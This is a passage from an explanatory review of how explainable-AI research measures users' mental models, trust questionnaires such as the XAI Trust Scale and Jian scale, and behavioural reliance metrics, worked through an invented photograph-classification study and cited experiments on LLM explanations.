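Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They asked people who knew strategy games to find flaws in the AI's reasoning, with or without the review process. Both groups could see the same explanations. People using the process filed an average of 13.2 problem reports each, compared with 6.3 in the other group, and were almost six times as likely to find any particular one of the 10 known flaws.

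People who have to answer more questions will naturally write more reports, but a higher proportion of their reports were also correct, which more writing alone wouldn't explain. A team could fairly conclude that the process helps people find faults, though it is less clear which part of it helps. Participants had to commit themselves before each decision, and Dodge and colleagues suspect that this kept them engaged, but they didn't test its effect separately.

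The process improves users' understanding while eliciting it, so it is a poor measure of what explanations alone achieve. If the researchers in the photograph study used it, they would need to use it in both groups, and their participants would probably understand the AI better than ordinary users do.

### Wrong models and how long they last

A user with a confident but wrong idea of how the AI works may be less cautious than a user with no idea. People "conjure fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, and these are often hard to break, according to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The paper lists this among the main lessons of the work that Charles River Analytics did with two universities in the DARPA program. The lesson is a summary of experience rather than a measured rate, but it is a good reason to count users' wrong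 statements about the system.

*Measures for explainable AI* suggests that misconceptions may persist because people protect simple, misleading beliefs with what psychologists call *knowledge shields*, arguments that let them dismiss whatever doesn't fit. A participant who believes that the AI recognizes vehicles by shape might blame each missed truck on a blurry photograph. Anderson and colleagues cite a six-week study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted how interruptible people's managers were. Explanations cleared up some misconceptions, but the overall structure of people's mental models changed little.

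### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overrate their own understanding, so asking them to rate it can be misleading, though it is easier than these other methods. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this bias in 2002 and named it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People think they understand how things like crossbows and bicycles work until somebody asks them to explain, and then they lower their ratings. One likely cause is that people mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

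Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in XAI. Their participants played the role of private lenders, and an AI estimated the risk that each borrower would default. The explanation shaded each fact about a borrower red or blue according to whether it raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part alone online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7.

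| When participants gave the rating | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Self-rated understanding fell when people saw their test results and, in the moderated study, when they had to write an explanation. Taking the test did not lower the ratings in either study, although later papers, including the one by Shymanski and colleagues, summarize the finding as a fall after a test. Online participants spent less time writing, about 7 minutes compared with 11, and may not have tried hard enough to notice what they didn't know.

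Online participants got 2.66 of the eight predictions right on average and moderated participants got 2.85, while random guessing would give 1.87. Participants rated their understanding above the middle of the scale even though they averaged less than one more correct prediction than guessing would give. Recordings of six people who thought aloud suggest why. For example, one noticed that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that another fact about them, such as their gender, also mattered.

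The evidence doesn't show that the explanations caused the whole illusion. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations, and nobody took the test without them, so we don't know how much the explanations helped. Telling people that they got three out of eight would also lower almost anyone's rating, whatever had made it high.

Even if people rate their understanding lower after writing an explanation, they may not have found a gap in their knowledge of the AI. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports experiments in which people rated their knowledge of how snow forms lower after trying to explain a zipper. Explaining something difficult may make people feel more ignorant in general. Researchers could check for this by asking participants to rate their knowledge of an unrelated subject before and after the explanation too. If both ratings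 fall equally, the drop is weak evidence of a gap in their knowledge of the AI.

The photograph study would need only one rating of understanding, taken before the prediction task. If the group with highlights rates its understanding higher but predicts no better, the researchers will have found the illusion without having to reveal anyone's results.

### Does good prediction show a good mental model?

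Users' predictions of what the AI will do would be a convenient measure of their understanding, since a computer can score them instantly. There is also a sound argument for this measure. Anderson and colleagues hold that a good mental model lets a person understand what a system does, and that a very good one lets them predict it. Someone who can't anticipate the AI at all presumably doesn't understand it.

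Users who describe a system well do not always predict its behavior well, so different methods of assessing understanding can give different results. Anderson's participants who received both explanations gave the best descriptions but made the worst predictions at some decisions. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew more adequate diagrams were not better at prediction. They also cite a simulated industrial process whose operators did well without fully understanding it. However, they point to evidence that different methods can agree, which is a reason to check for agreement in each study.

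Part of the disagreement comes from what the test cases require. For example, one participant might think the AI recognizes vehicles by their shape, while another has worked out that it relies on shadows.

| Photograph | Prediction from "it recognizes vehicles" | Prediction from "it relies on shadows" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in sunshine | vehicle | vehicle |
| Empty field | no vehicle | no vehicle |
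| Truck under trees | vehicle | no vehicle |
| Shed with a dark shadow | no vehicle | vehicle |

If the test contains only sunny trucks and empty fields, both participants get full marks and the researchers can't tell which of them understands the AI. Only the last two kinds of photograph distinguish between them. In practice, the advice to have a clear rationale for the choice of cases means that researchers should first write down the wrong mental models they expect, ideally from pilot interviews, and then find photographs on which each would lead to a wrong prediction.

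Even then, a participant might correctly predict the AI's answers for nine out of ten such photographs but leave shadows out of a diagram of how it works, probably because they have picked up a pattern that they can't put into words. Another might include the shadows but predict badly, because they know that shadows matter but not how dark a shadow has to be. An analyst who must decide on the spot whether to overrule the AI is better off with the first kind of knowledge, while a supervisor who has to warn colleagues about its weaknesses needs the second.

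## Measuring trust with questionnaires

A participant who works out that the AI in the photograph study misses trucks under trees might trust it slightly less or not at all. A test of mental models can't show which, so researchers measure trust separately. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire.

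Most of this research borrows its definition from Lee and See (2004), who described trust in automation as an attitude, the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose by it. A crowd worker who earns the same whether or not they miss a truck has little to lose. In *Distrust in (X)AI*, Scharowski and Perrig (2023) list the use of simplified tasks that create no uncertainty as one of the field's measurement problems. A bonus for each correct final answer would give participants in the photograph study a small stake, though far less than an analyst has.

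### Eight items from four older scales

Hoffman and colleagues assembled the XAI Trust Scale from existing questionnaires. Five of its eight items go back to Cahour and Forzy, who studied drivers learning to use cruise control. Another comes from the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. The last two come from Schaefer's scale for robots and Madsen and Gregor's for decision aids. Participants rate each item from 1 to 5, as on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The table paraphrases the items and gives one invented participant's answers.

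| Item | Statement | Adapted from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have confidence in the AI and think it works well | Cahour and Forzy | 4 |
| 2 | I can easily predict its outputs | Cahour and Forzy | 3 |
| 3 | It is very reliable, and always correct | Cahour and Forzy | 5 |
| 4 | I feel safe relying on it for right answers | Cahour and Forzy | 4 |
| 5 | It is efficient, meaning very quick | Cahour and Forzy | 5 |
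| 6 | I am wary of it | Jian and colleagues | 2 |
| 7 | It does the task better than a beginner would | Schaefer | 4 |
| 8 | I like making decisions with it | Madsen and Gregor | 4 |

Agreeing with item 6 means trusting the AI less, so researchers have to reverse that answer by subtracting it from 6. The 2 becomes a 4, which makes the total 33 out of 40 and the mean 4.1. Without the reversal the mean would be 3.9, which looks just as plausible, so nobody would notice the mistake from the result.

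Hoffman and colleagues changed the items they adapted from Cahour and Forzy. They narrowed a question about whether a tool was efficient at what it does to one about speed. They also split a single question about whether the tool was reliable and safe into items 3 and 4, and added to item 3 the claim that the tool is always correct.

### When a high score is a bad sign

Item 3 is false for the AI in the photograph study, because the AI is right 80 percent of the time. The participant who answered 5 is mistaken, and the mistake raises the trust score. Item 7 is true, because the AI gets 32 photographs right and the average participant working alone gets 28.

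A user who knew everything about the AI that its developers know might reasonably answer 4, 4, 1, 2, 5, 4, 5 and 4, strongly rejecting item 3 and reporting some wariness on item 6. With item 6 reversed, these answers total 27, a mean of 3.4. The best-informed person in the study would then score well below the participant in the table.

Suppose the group without explanations has a mean trust score of 3.5 and the group with highlights has 3.9. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the highlights probably raised trust. The scale can't show whether the increase was justified.

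The researchers can learn more by also asking people what percentage of the photographs the AI got right, because that answer can be checked. Suppose the group without explanations guesses 79 percent on average and the group with highlights guesses 88 percent. The true figure is 80 percent, so the highlights made people overestimate the AI by eight points, or about three photographs out of 40. If the researchers reported only the trust scores, they would present the same result as a success.

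Schaefer's original scale asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet each criterion (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*). Hoffman and colleagues found this format troublesome for some items, and it is odd to ask what percentage of the time a machine acts consistently. But a percentage can be compared with how often the robot actually meets the criterion, while an answer like "I agree somewhat" can't.

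The guesses need some care too.

- An average can hide large errors. If half a group guesses 60 percent and the other half 98, the average is 79, but a typical member is 19 points out. Researchers should also report the average distance between each guess and the true figure.
- A correct total can go with a wrong idea of where the AI fails. Suppose the AI gets 31 of 34 photographs of open ground right, but only one of six that show trucks under trees. Someone who guesses 80 percent for both kinds has the total right and would still trust the AI in the woods. Asking for a guess about each kind would reveal this.
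- Because participants never learn the right answers, the 79 percent may owe more to what people expect of AI in general than to anything they noticed. The gap between the groups is sounder evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

### Reliability by inheritance

Hoffman and colleagues did not test the trust scale before recommending it. Most of its items overlap with those of the Jian scale, and its items resemble those of Madsen and Gregor's scale. Because both older scales had shown high reliability, Hoffman and colleagues asserted that the new one is reliable too. They assumed its content validity on the same grounds.

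The overlap is smaller than this suggests, at most half the items. The Jian scale has items on confidence, dependability, security and wariness, which correspond roughly to items 1, 3, 4 and 6. It has none on predictability, speed, outperforming a beginner or liking to use the system.

Even a complete overlap in items would not guarantee the same reliability, because reliability depends on the number of items and how people answer them as a set. Madsen and Gregor reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. If that covers all 25 of their items, the average correlation between items was about 0.39, and eight items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.83. That would be respectable, but it is a guess about a questionnaire nobody had yet completed.

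### What the later tests found

Three members of Scharowski's team, led by Sebastian Perrig, published the first test in 2023, using an AI that valued real estate. The XAI Trust Scale showed good psychometric quality after they removed one item. If the scale has to lose an item, the wary one is the obvious candidate because it is the only one worded negatively. The Jian scale did worse, and was acceptable only when the researchers removed two items and treated trust and distrust as separate factors. The AI in this study always worked well, so the test couldn't show how either scale performs when a system deserves distrust.

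Scharowski and colleagues therefore ran a much larger, preregistered study. They recruited 1,500 people online and kept 1,485, all in the United States, after removing incomplete, careless or ineligible responses. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, with one system behaving well and the other failing. The good chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The bad vehicle approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants rated their trust after each video, which produced 2,970 sets of answers.

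The first version of the paper presents evidence that the XAI Trust Scale is reliable and valid in several ways, including that it separates good systems from bad ones. Scharowski and colleagues' criticism of structure applied only to the Jian scale. They concluded that the XAI Trust Scale measures only trust, and that neither scale, as it stands, is ideal for measuring both trust and distrust. The conference version (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the more popular Jian scale and reports the XAI Trust Scale's results in the supplementary materials.

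This is much better evidence than inference from older scales, but the test was easy. A chatbot that says the sky is brown is obviously much worse than a good one, whereas most XAI studies compare two versions of a system that works fairly well. Participants also only watched videos, although Hoffman and colleagues wrote the scale for people with considerable experience of the system.

### Are trust and distrust two things?

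The Jian scale has 12 items, answered from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of a single dimension. Researchers who accept this conclusion reverse-score the five negative items and average all 12.

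Scharowski and colleagues tested that conclusion with *confirmatory factor analysis*. Researchers using this method specify in advance which items belong to which factor, then check how closely that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, which should be below 0.06.

| Structure of the Jian scale | Participants | CFI | RMSEA |
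|---|---|---|---|
| One factor (Scharowski and colleagues) | 1,485 | 0.887 | 0.157 |
| Two factors (Scharowski and colleagues) | 1,485 | 0.952 | 0.103 |
| Two factors (McGrath and colleagues) | 270 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The bottom row comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025), which validated the Jian scale. Two factors clearly fit better than one, but the RMSEA did not fall below the usual limit in either study, so the two-factor version is still an imperfect description.

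There are theoretical reasons to expect trust and distrust to be separate factors. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that both help people cope with uncertainty. People who trust disregard the possible bad outcomes and go ahead, while people who distrust focus on them and take precautions. A person can do both with the same system, and probably should if it is good at some tasks and bad at others. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references.

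A single score does not distinguish people who both trust and distrust an AI from people who have no opinion of it yet. Suppose a newcomer who knows nothing about the AI rates every trust item and every distrust item 2. An experienced analyst, who relies on the AI over open ground but rechecks everything in woodland, rates them all 6. After the distrust items are reverse-scored, the newcomer averages 3.7 and the analyst 4.3, so both look roughly neutral even though the analyst has good reasons for both trust and distrust.

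The opposing explanation is that people sometimes misread or skim past negative statements, so negative items can cluster together whatever they are about. This has happened with usability questionnaires, where researchers decided not to treat the clusters as separate qualities. Scharowski and Perrig leave the question open in their position paper, and the 2024 study acknowledges the problem without resolving it.

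The study offers some evidence beyond the clustering that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, or about −0.77 after correcting for the unreliability of both scores, which is well short of −1. Positive emotions were related more strongly to trust (0.41) than to distrust (−0.17), and negative emotions were related more strongly to distrust (0.46) than to trust (−0.32). Two separate attitudes would produce this pattern, but a single attitude might also produce it if people answer positive items alike and negative items alike, so I would not call the matter settled. Evidence about behavior would help more, such as a finding that distrust scores predict when people reject the AI's advice and trust scores do not.

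McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they still average all 12 items into one trust score because the items are highly consistent overall. That is a weak reason, because items that measure two factors can also be highly consistent overall. If items correlated at 0.7 within each factor and at 0.5 across factors, the 12 items together would have an alpha of about 0.95, close to what McGrath and colleagues report. Scharowski and colleagues advise against a single score and recommend one average for the five distrust items, without reversing them, and another for the seven trust items. This is safer, because anyone who wants a single score can still calculate it from the two averages.

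The dispute matters for the XAI Trust Scale because the scale has only one negative item. A single item can't form a factor of its own, so the scale would have measured "only trust" however participants felt. Yet Hoffman and colleagues write that a trust measure "must be sensitive to the emergence of negative trusting states." The negative item, which is about wariness, is also an awkward choice. In McGrath and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the Jian scale's wariness item was the only one that loaded on both factors (0.40 and 0.48). That makes sense, since people can be wary of a system they trust.

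For the photograph study, the XAI Trust Scale is adequate if the researchers report item 6 separately as well as in the mean. If the main claim were that explanations teach people when to distrust the AI, the Jian scale with two scores would be better, though participants may not see how "underhanded" could apply to software that looks for trucks.

### One right level of trust, or several?

Lee and See introduced the term *trust calibration* for how well a person's trust matches what the system deserves. Too much trust leads people to misuse the system, and too little leads them to neglect a useful tool. McGrath and colleagues similarly consider it crucial to identify the optimal level of trust, and point out that the results of trusting too much range from inconvenient to catastrophic. Others have since refined the idea by calling trust *warranted* when the AI deserves it, and distrust warranted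 when the system is bad.

Hoffman and colleagues object to aiming for "single stable states" of trust or for a number that ignores context. In their view, users keep exploring a system for as long as they use it, and unforeseen circumstances will arise in which the AI should not be trusted even though it is working as designed. For example, an AI trained on summer photographs might work as designed on snow-covered ground and still be wrong, so an analyst would need a different level of trust in January than in July.

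The two views differ less than they seem to. A researcher can measure calibration without a single figure for all conditions, by comparing trust with accuracy separately for open ground and woodland, or for summer and winter. Hoffman and colleagues reject treating one overall figure as the goal, and the woodland example suggests they are right.

A more practical objection to trust calibration is that researchers define and measure it in many ways, which is why *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) does not build on it. Part of the trouble is that trust scores and accuracy have different units, so nobody can say whether a trust score of 3.9 out of 5 is too high for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. The best reason to ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy is that their estimate has the same units as its actual accuracy, even though it measures a belief and not the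 whole attitude of trust.

Scharowski, in a doctoral thesis examined in 2024, calls the evidence that explanations raise trust inconclusive. Researchers often write their own trust questions for a single study, which makes results hard to combine. Even if explanations consistently raised trust, that would be an improvement only where people had trusted the system too little.

### Asking more than once

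If trust changes during a study, a single questionnaire at the end records only its final level. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeated ratings, which can show whether trust is moving toward an appropriate level and how people maintain it after the AI makes a mistake.

Answering a questionnaire interrupts people's work and may change how they see the AI, so McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version of the Jian scale. The items cover confidence in the AI, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. The researchers tested the short form in two experiments with 182 and 180 people. About half of the participants answered the short form, and the rest answered the full scale.

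The short form did at least as well as the original. In the experiment that varied how well an AI assistant performed, it separated the good assistant from the bad one by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the full scale. It also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's advice. But participants only read descriptions of the assistant and answered once each, so the experiments don't show how well the short form works for repeated use, which is its purpose. The short form also drops every negative item, so it can't detect distrust as a separate attitude.

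Repeated ratings are most informative when they concern particular answers from the AI. In the photograph study, the researchers could pick ten photographs, five of which the AI gets wrong, and ask after each one how far the participant trusts this answer, from 1 to 5. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Average trust in the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
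| Highlights | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

People who saw highlights trusted the AI more whether it was right or wrong about a photograph, but the increase was much larger when it was wrong, so they had become worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. The full scale, which they completed after the last photograph, would have shown only that their trust went up.

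## Measuring reliance from what users do

Hoffman and colleagues call for appropriate reliance but give no formula for it, asking only whether users would follow the machine's advice. *Measures for explainable AI* adds that appropriate reliance "hinges on appropriate trust", but qualifies this with "presumably". To find out whether people in the photograph study followed the AI's good answers and resisted its bad ones, researchers have to use measures from later work.

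A questionnaire can't establish how much users rely on an AI, because attitude and action can differ. A driver may trust a navigation app but ignore its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that self-confidence and a sense of risk also affect the decision to follow advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they agreed with its advice, so their statements accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in their behavior.

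In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report in questionnaires, from demonstrated trust, which they show in their behavior. Miller recommends measuring both, because an explanation should not make people rely on a system they say they distrust.

### Six ways of counting

In the photograph study, the 40 answers that an average participant gives before seeing the AI's fall into four groups.

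| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 24 | 4 |
| First answer wrong | 8 | 4 |

Since the only possible answers are "vehicle" and "no vehicle", a participant who makes the same mistake as the AI also agrees with it. That leaves 12 disagreements. Participants should switch to the AI's answer on the eight where the AI is right and keep their own answer on the four where they are right.

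Suppose that participants without highlights switch to the AI's answer on four of the eight and keep their own answer on three of the four. Participants with highlights switch on six of the eight and keep their own answer on two of the four. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the usual measures have the following values.

| Measure | What researchers count | No highlights | Highlights | What it misses |
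|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's, out of 40 | 33 (83%) | 36 (90%) | whether the AI was right, and whether people needed its advice |
| Switching rate | changes to the AI's answer, out of 12 disagreements | 5 (42%) | 8 (67%) | whether the AI was right |
| Over-reliance | wrong AI answers that people end up sharing, out of 8 | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) | that people had made four of these mistakes unaided |
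| Under-reliance | right AI answers that people reject, out of 32 | 4 (13%) | 2 (6%) | that people already had 24 of the 32 right |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice, out of 8 | 4 (50%) | 6 (75%) | what people do with wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | refusals of wrong advice, out of 4 | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) | what people do with right advice |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two ratios at the bottom of the table:

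relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases where the AI was right and the first answer wrong

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / all cases where the AI was wrong and the first answer right

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If someone says "vehicle", the AI says "vehicle" and the final answer is "vehicle", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This also excludes the four photographs on which both are wrong, even though a highlight on an empty patch of field might have made someone reconsider.

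Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behavior. Thirteen reported over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The review found little consensus, and studies can calculate the same measure differently. Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for people who abandon a right answer for a wrong one. By that definition, the group without highlights over-relies on one photograph in four, or 25 percent, while the table gives 63 percent for the same people. Some researchers also divide switches by all decisions instead of by disagreements, which would turn 42 and 67 percent into 13 and 20, so studies need to report their denominators.

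### More agreement without more discernment

Someone who adopts every AI answer scores 100 percent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, so researchers need to consider both scores together. The simplest way is to compare how often people switch after right advice with how often they switch after wrong advice.

1. Without highlights, participants switch after right advice 50 percent of the time. They hold out against wrong advice 75 percent of the time, so they switch after wrong advice 25 percent of the time. The gap is 25 points.
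2. With highlights, they switch after right advice 75 percent of the time and after wrong advice 50 percent of the time. The gap is again 25 points.

The result is the same for the odds of switching, which were three times as high after right advice as after wrong advice in both groups. The highlights made people follow the AI more often but did not make them better at telling when to follow it. People still got one more photograph right on average, because when they disagreed with the AI, it was right twice as often as they were.

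The highlights would look successful if we reported only relative AI reliance, and harmful if we reported only over-reliance. With 60 people in each group, the true difference between the two gaps could be up to about 10 points in either direction, even if we treat every answer as independent, so the example can't rule out a modest change in discernment.

The ratios are also based on few cases. An average participant has only four chances to resist wrong advice, and a participant with none has no ratio. Pooling the cases within each group avoids undefined ratios but gives more weight to people who disagree with the AI more often. Comparing novices with analysts is riskier because an analyst's few wrong first answers are probably on the hardest photographs, so the analyst's ratio is based on harder decisions.

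### Explanations written by language models

The pattern in the example has appeared in several recent experiments. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, preregistered a study of 320 people. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The other groups also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

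People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style seemed to put people off. Accuracy didn't change detectably. When Marusich and colleagues split the decisions by whether the prediction was right, they found that explanations had raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. They had not planned that split, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance. They also generated explanations with models newer than GPT-4o and found nothing in the text that led them to expect a different pattern.

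A rise in appropriate reliance doesn't necessarily mean that users have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down by type of input. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). The effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice also didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as better discernment. When an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes users agree with it more, whether or not it is right, will raise the share of appropriate decisions.

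The reader's ability to check the answer may matter more than how well the explanation reads. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not verify the solutions they were shown. They were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw a reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working toward an answer) or an explanation written afterwards. Only dual explanations, which argue both for and against the answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

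*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where an ordinary explanation did help. One experiment used visual puzzles, where people work out the missing panel in a pattern, and another used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. The researchers measured how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong, which the researchers call recovery.

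| Task and support | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, model's probability for each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were not significant. On the LSAT, people who read the model's explanations did better in both columns, which more agreement with the model could not produce alone. The results probably differ because a reader can check a written argument against the question's text but can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern. The experiments also used different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT), so the task may not be the whole cause.

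The evidence on recovery is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery on the LSAT as for accuracy, and the value looks far too large for recovery rates this close together in groups of 20. One of the two is probably a copying error. Recovery also depends on ability. People who worked on the puzzles without AI got only 24.6 percent right, so many who failed to recover may have rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one, which would not be over-reliance.

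### What reduces over-reliance

Giving people something to check seems to help with chatbots too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones, though it adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes the same experiments as finding that explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and that contradictions within an answer acted as a warning sign. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. If so, explanations may suppress the curiosity that Hoffman and colleagues hoped they would satisfy.

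*PaperTrail* covers other 2025 experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. In the photograph study, a stern warning might raise holding out from two of four cases to three of four, but lower switching from six of eight to four of eight. Over-reliance would fall because people were more cautious, but they would be no better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

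Reliance also depends on effort and stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to over-rely when a right answer was worth the effort, as in avoiding an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little depended on it, as in judging the mood of a tweet. The interventions they list as having a positive influence include methods that make people think before accepting advice. *Is That Clear?* notes that such methods can reduce over-reliance even though people rate them less favorably. A team that chose between explanations by satisfaction score could therefore reject the one that better reduces over-reliance.

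Older kinds of explanation have a mixed record. The review lists explanations that show similar examples or mark important features under "no effect". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) suggests that a null result can come from two opposite changes. Explanations with examples raised how often people switched to right advice by between 0.3 and 32.9 percent compared with feature-based ones. They also lowered how often people resisted wrong advice by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent compared with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, but the directions match the invented results for the photographs.

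Schemmer and colleagues' experiment appears more favorable. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. They chose each person's 16 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, although it was 86 percent accurate overall.

| | Switched to right advice | Held out against wrong advice | Gap in switching between right and wrong advice |
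|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 1.5 points |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.87% | 69.45% | 8.3 points |

The rise in switching was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in holding out was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not simply relying on the AI more, because that would also have reduced holding out. They also read the 71.87 percent as a sign that people without explanations could spot wrong advice. But those people switched almost as often after wrong advice (28 percent) as after right advice (30 percent), so they could hardly tell the two apart and kept most of their first answers, right or wrong.

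The highlighted words may have improved on that. The gap grew by 6.9 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published tests, is roughly −5 to 19. Trust scores were almost identical in the two groups, another sign that questionnaires may reveal little about switching.

### Following too often, or at the wrong moments

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition mixes two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases, and these problems need different remedies.

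Their *reliance level* is the probability that someone follows the AI when the two disagree. In the photograph study, it is 5/12 without highlights and 8/12 with them. They compare each group with an ideal user who sees the photograph and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

1. If the ideal user could always tell who was right, that user would get 36 photographs right, because nothing can rescue the four on which both answers are wrong. This user follows the AI on 8 of the 12 disagreements, so 8/12 is the appropriate reliance level.
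2. An ideal user who could follow the AI on only 5 of the 12 would spend all five on photographs where it was right, and would finish with 33.
3. The distance from 36 to 33 is the *reliance loss*, and the distance from 33 to the group's real score is the *discrimination loss*.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Best score at that level | 33 | 36 |
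| Real score | 31 | 32 |
| Reliance loss | 3 photographs | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 2 photographs | 4 photographs |

By this definition, the group with highlights relies on the AI as much as it should, and all of its loss comes from following the AI on the wrong photographs. The group without highlights follows the AI too seldom, and might gain more from being told that it is right 80 percent of the time. Yet the traditional count gives that group 63 percent over-reliance and only 13 percent under-reliance, which suggests that it should follow the AI less often. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition partly because of contradictions like this one.

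The discrimination loss doubles even though the gap in switching stays at 25 points. To avoid any loss, someone who follows the AI five times can pick any five of the eight good opportunities, whereas someone who follows it eight times has to find all eight. So a larger discrimination loss doesn't prove that an explanation has made people less discerning, and researchers should report the gap in switching as well.

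Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gain that a perfect combination of person and AI could achieve over the better of the two alone. Here that gain is 36 − 32, or four photographs, so the losses without highlights are 0.75 and 0.5. The 36 is optimistic because nobody can always tell from a photograph which answer is right. They also calculate a more cautious version by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions about real experiments still held.

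Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three of those experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and blamed over-reliance when explanations did not help. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. In a hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained little by consulting their own judgment, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI alone, whatever the explanations were like.

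### When participants see the advice

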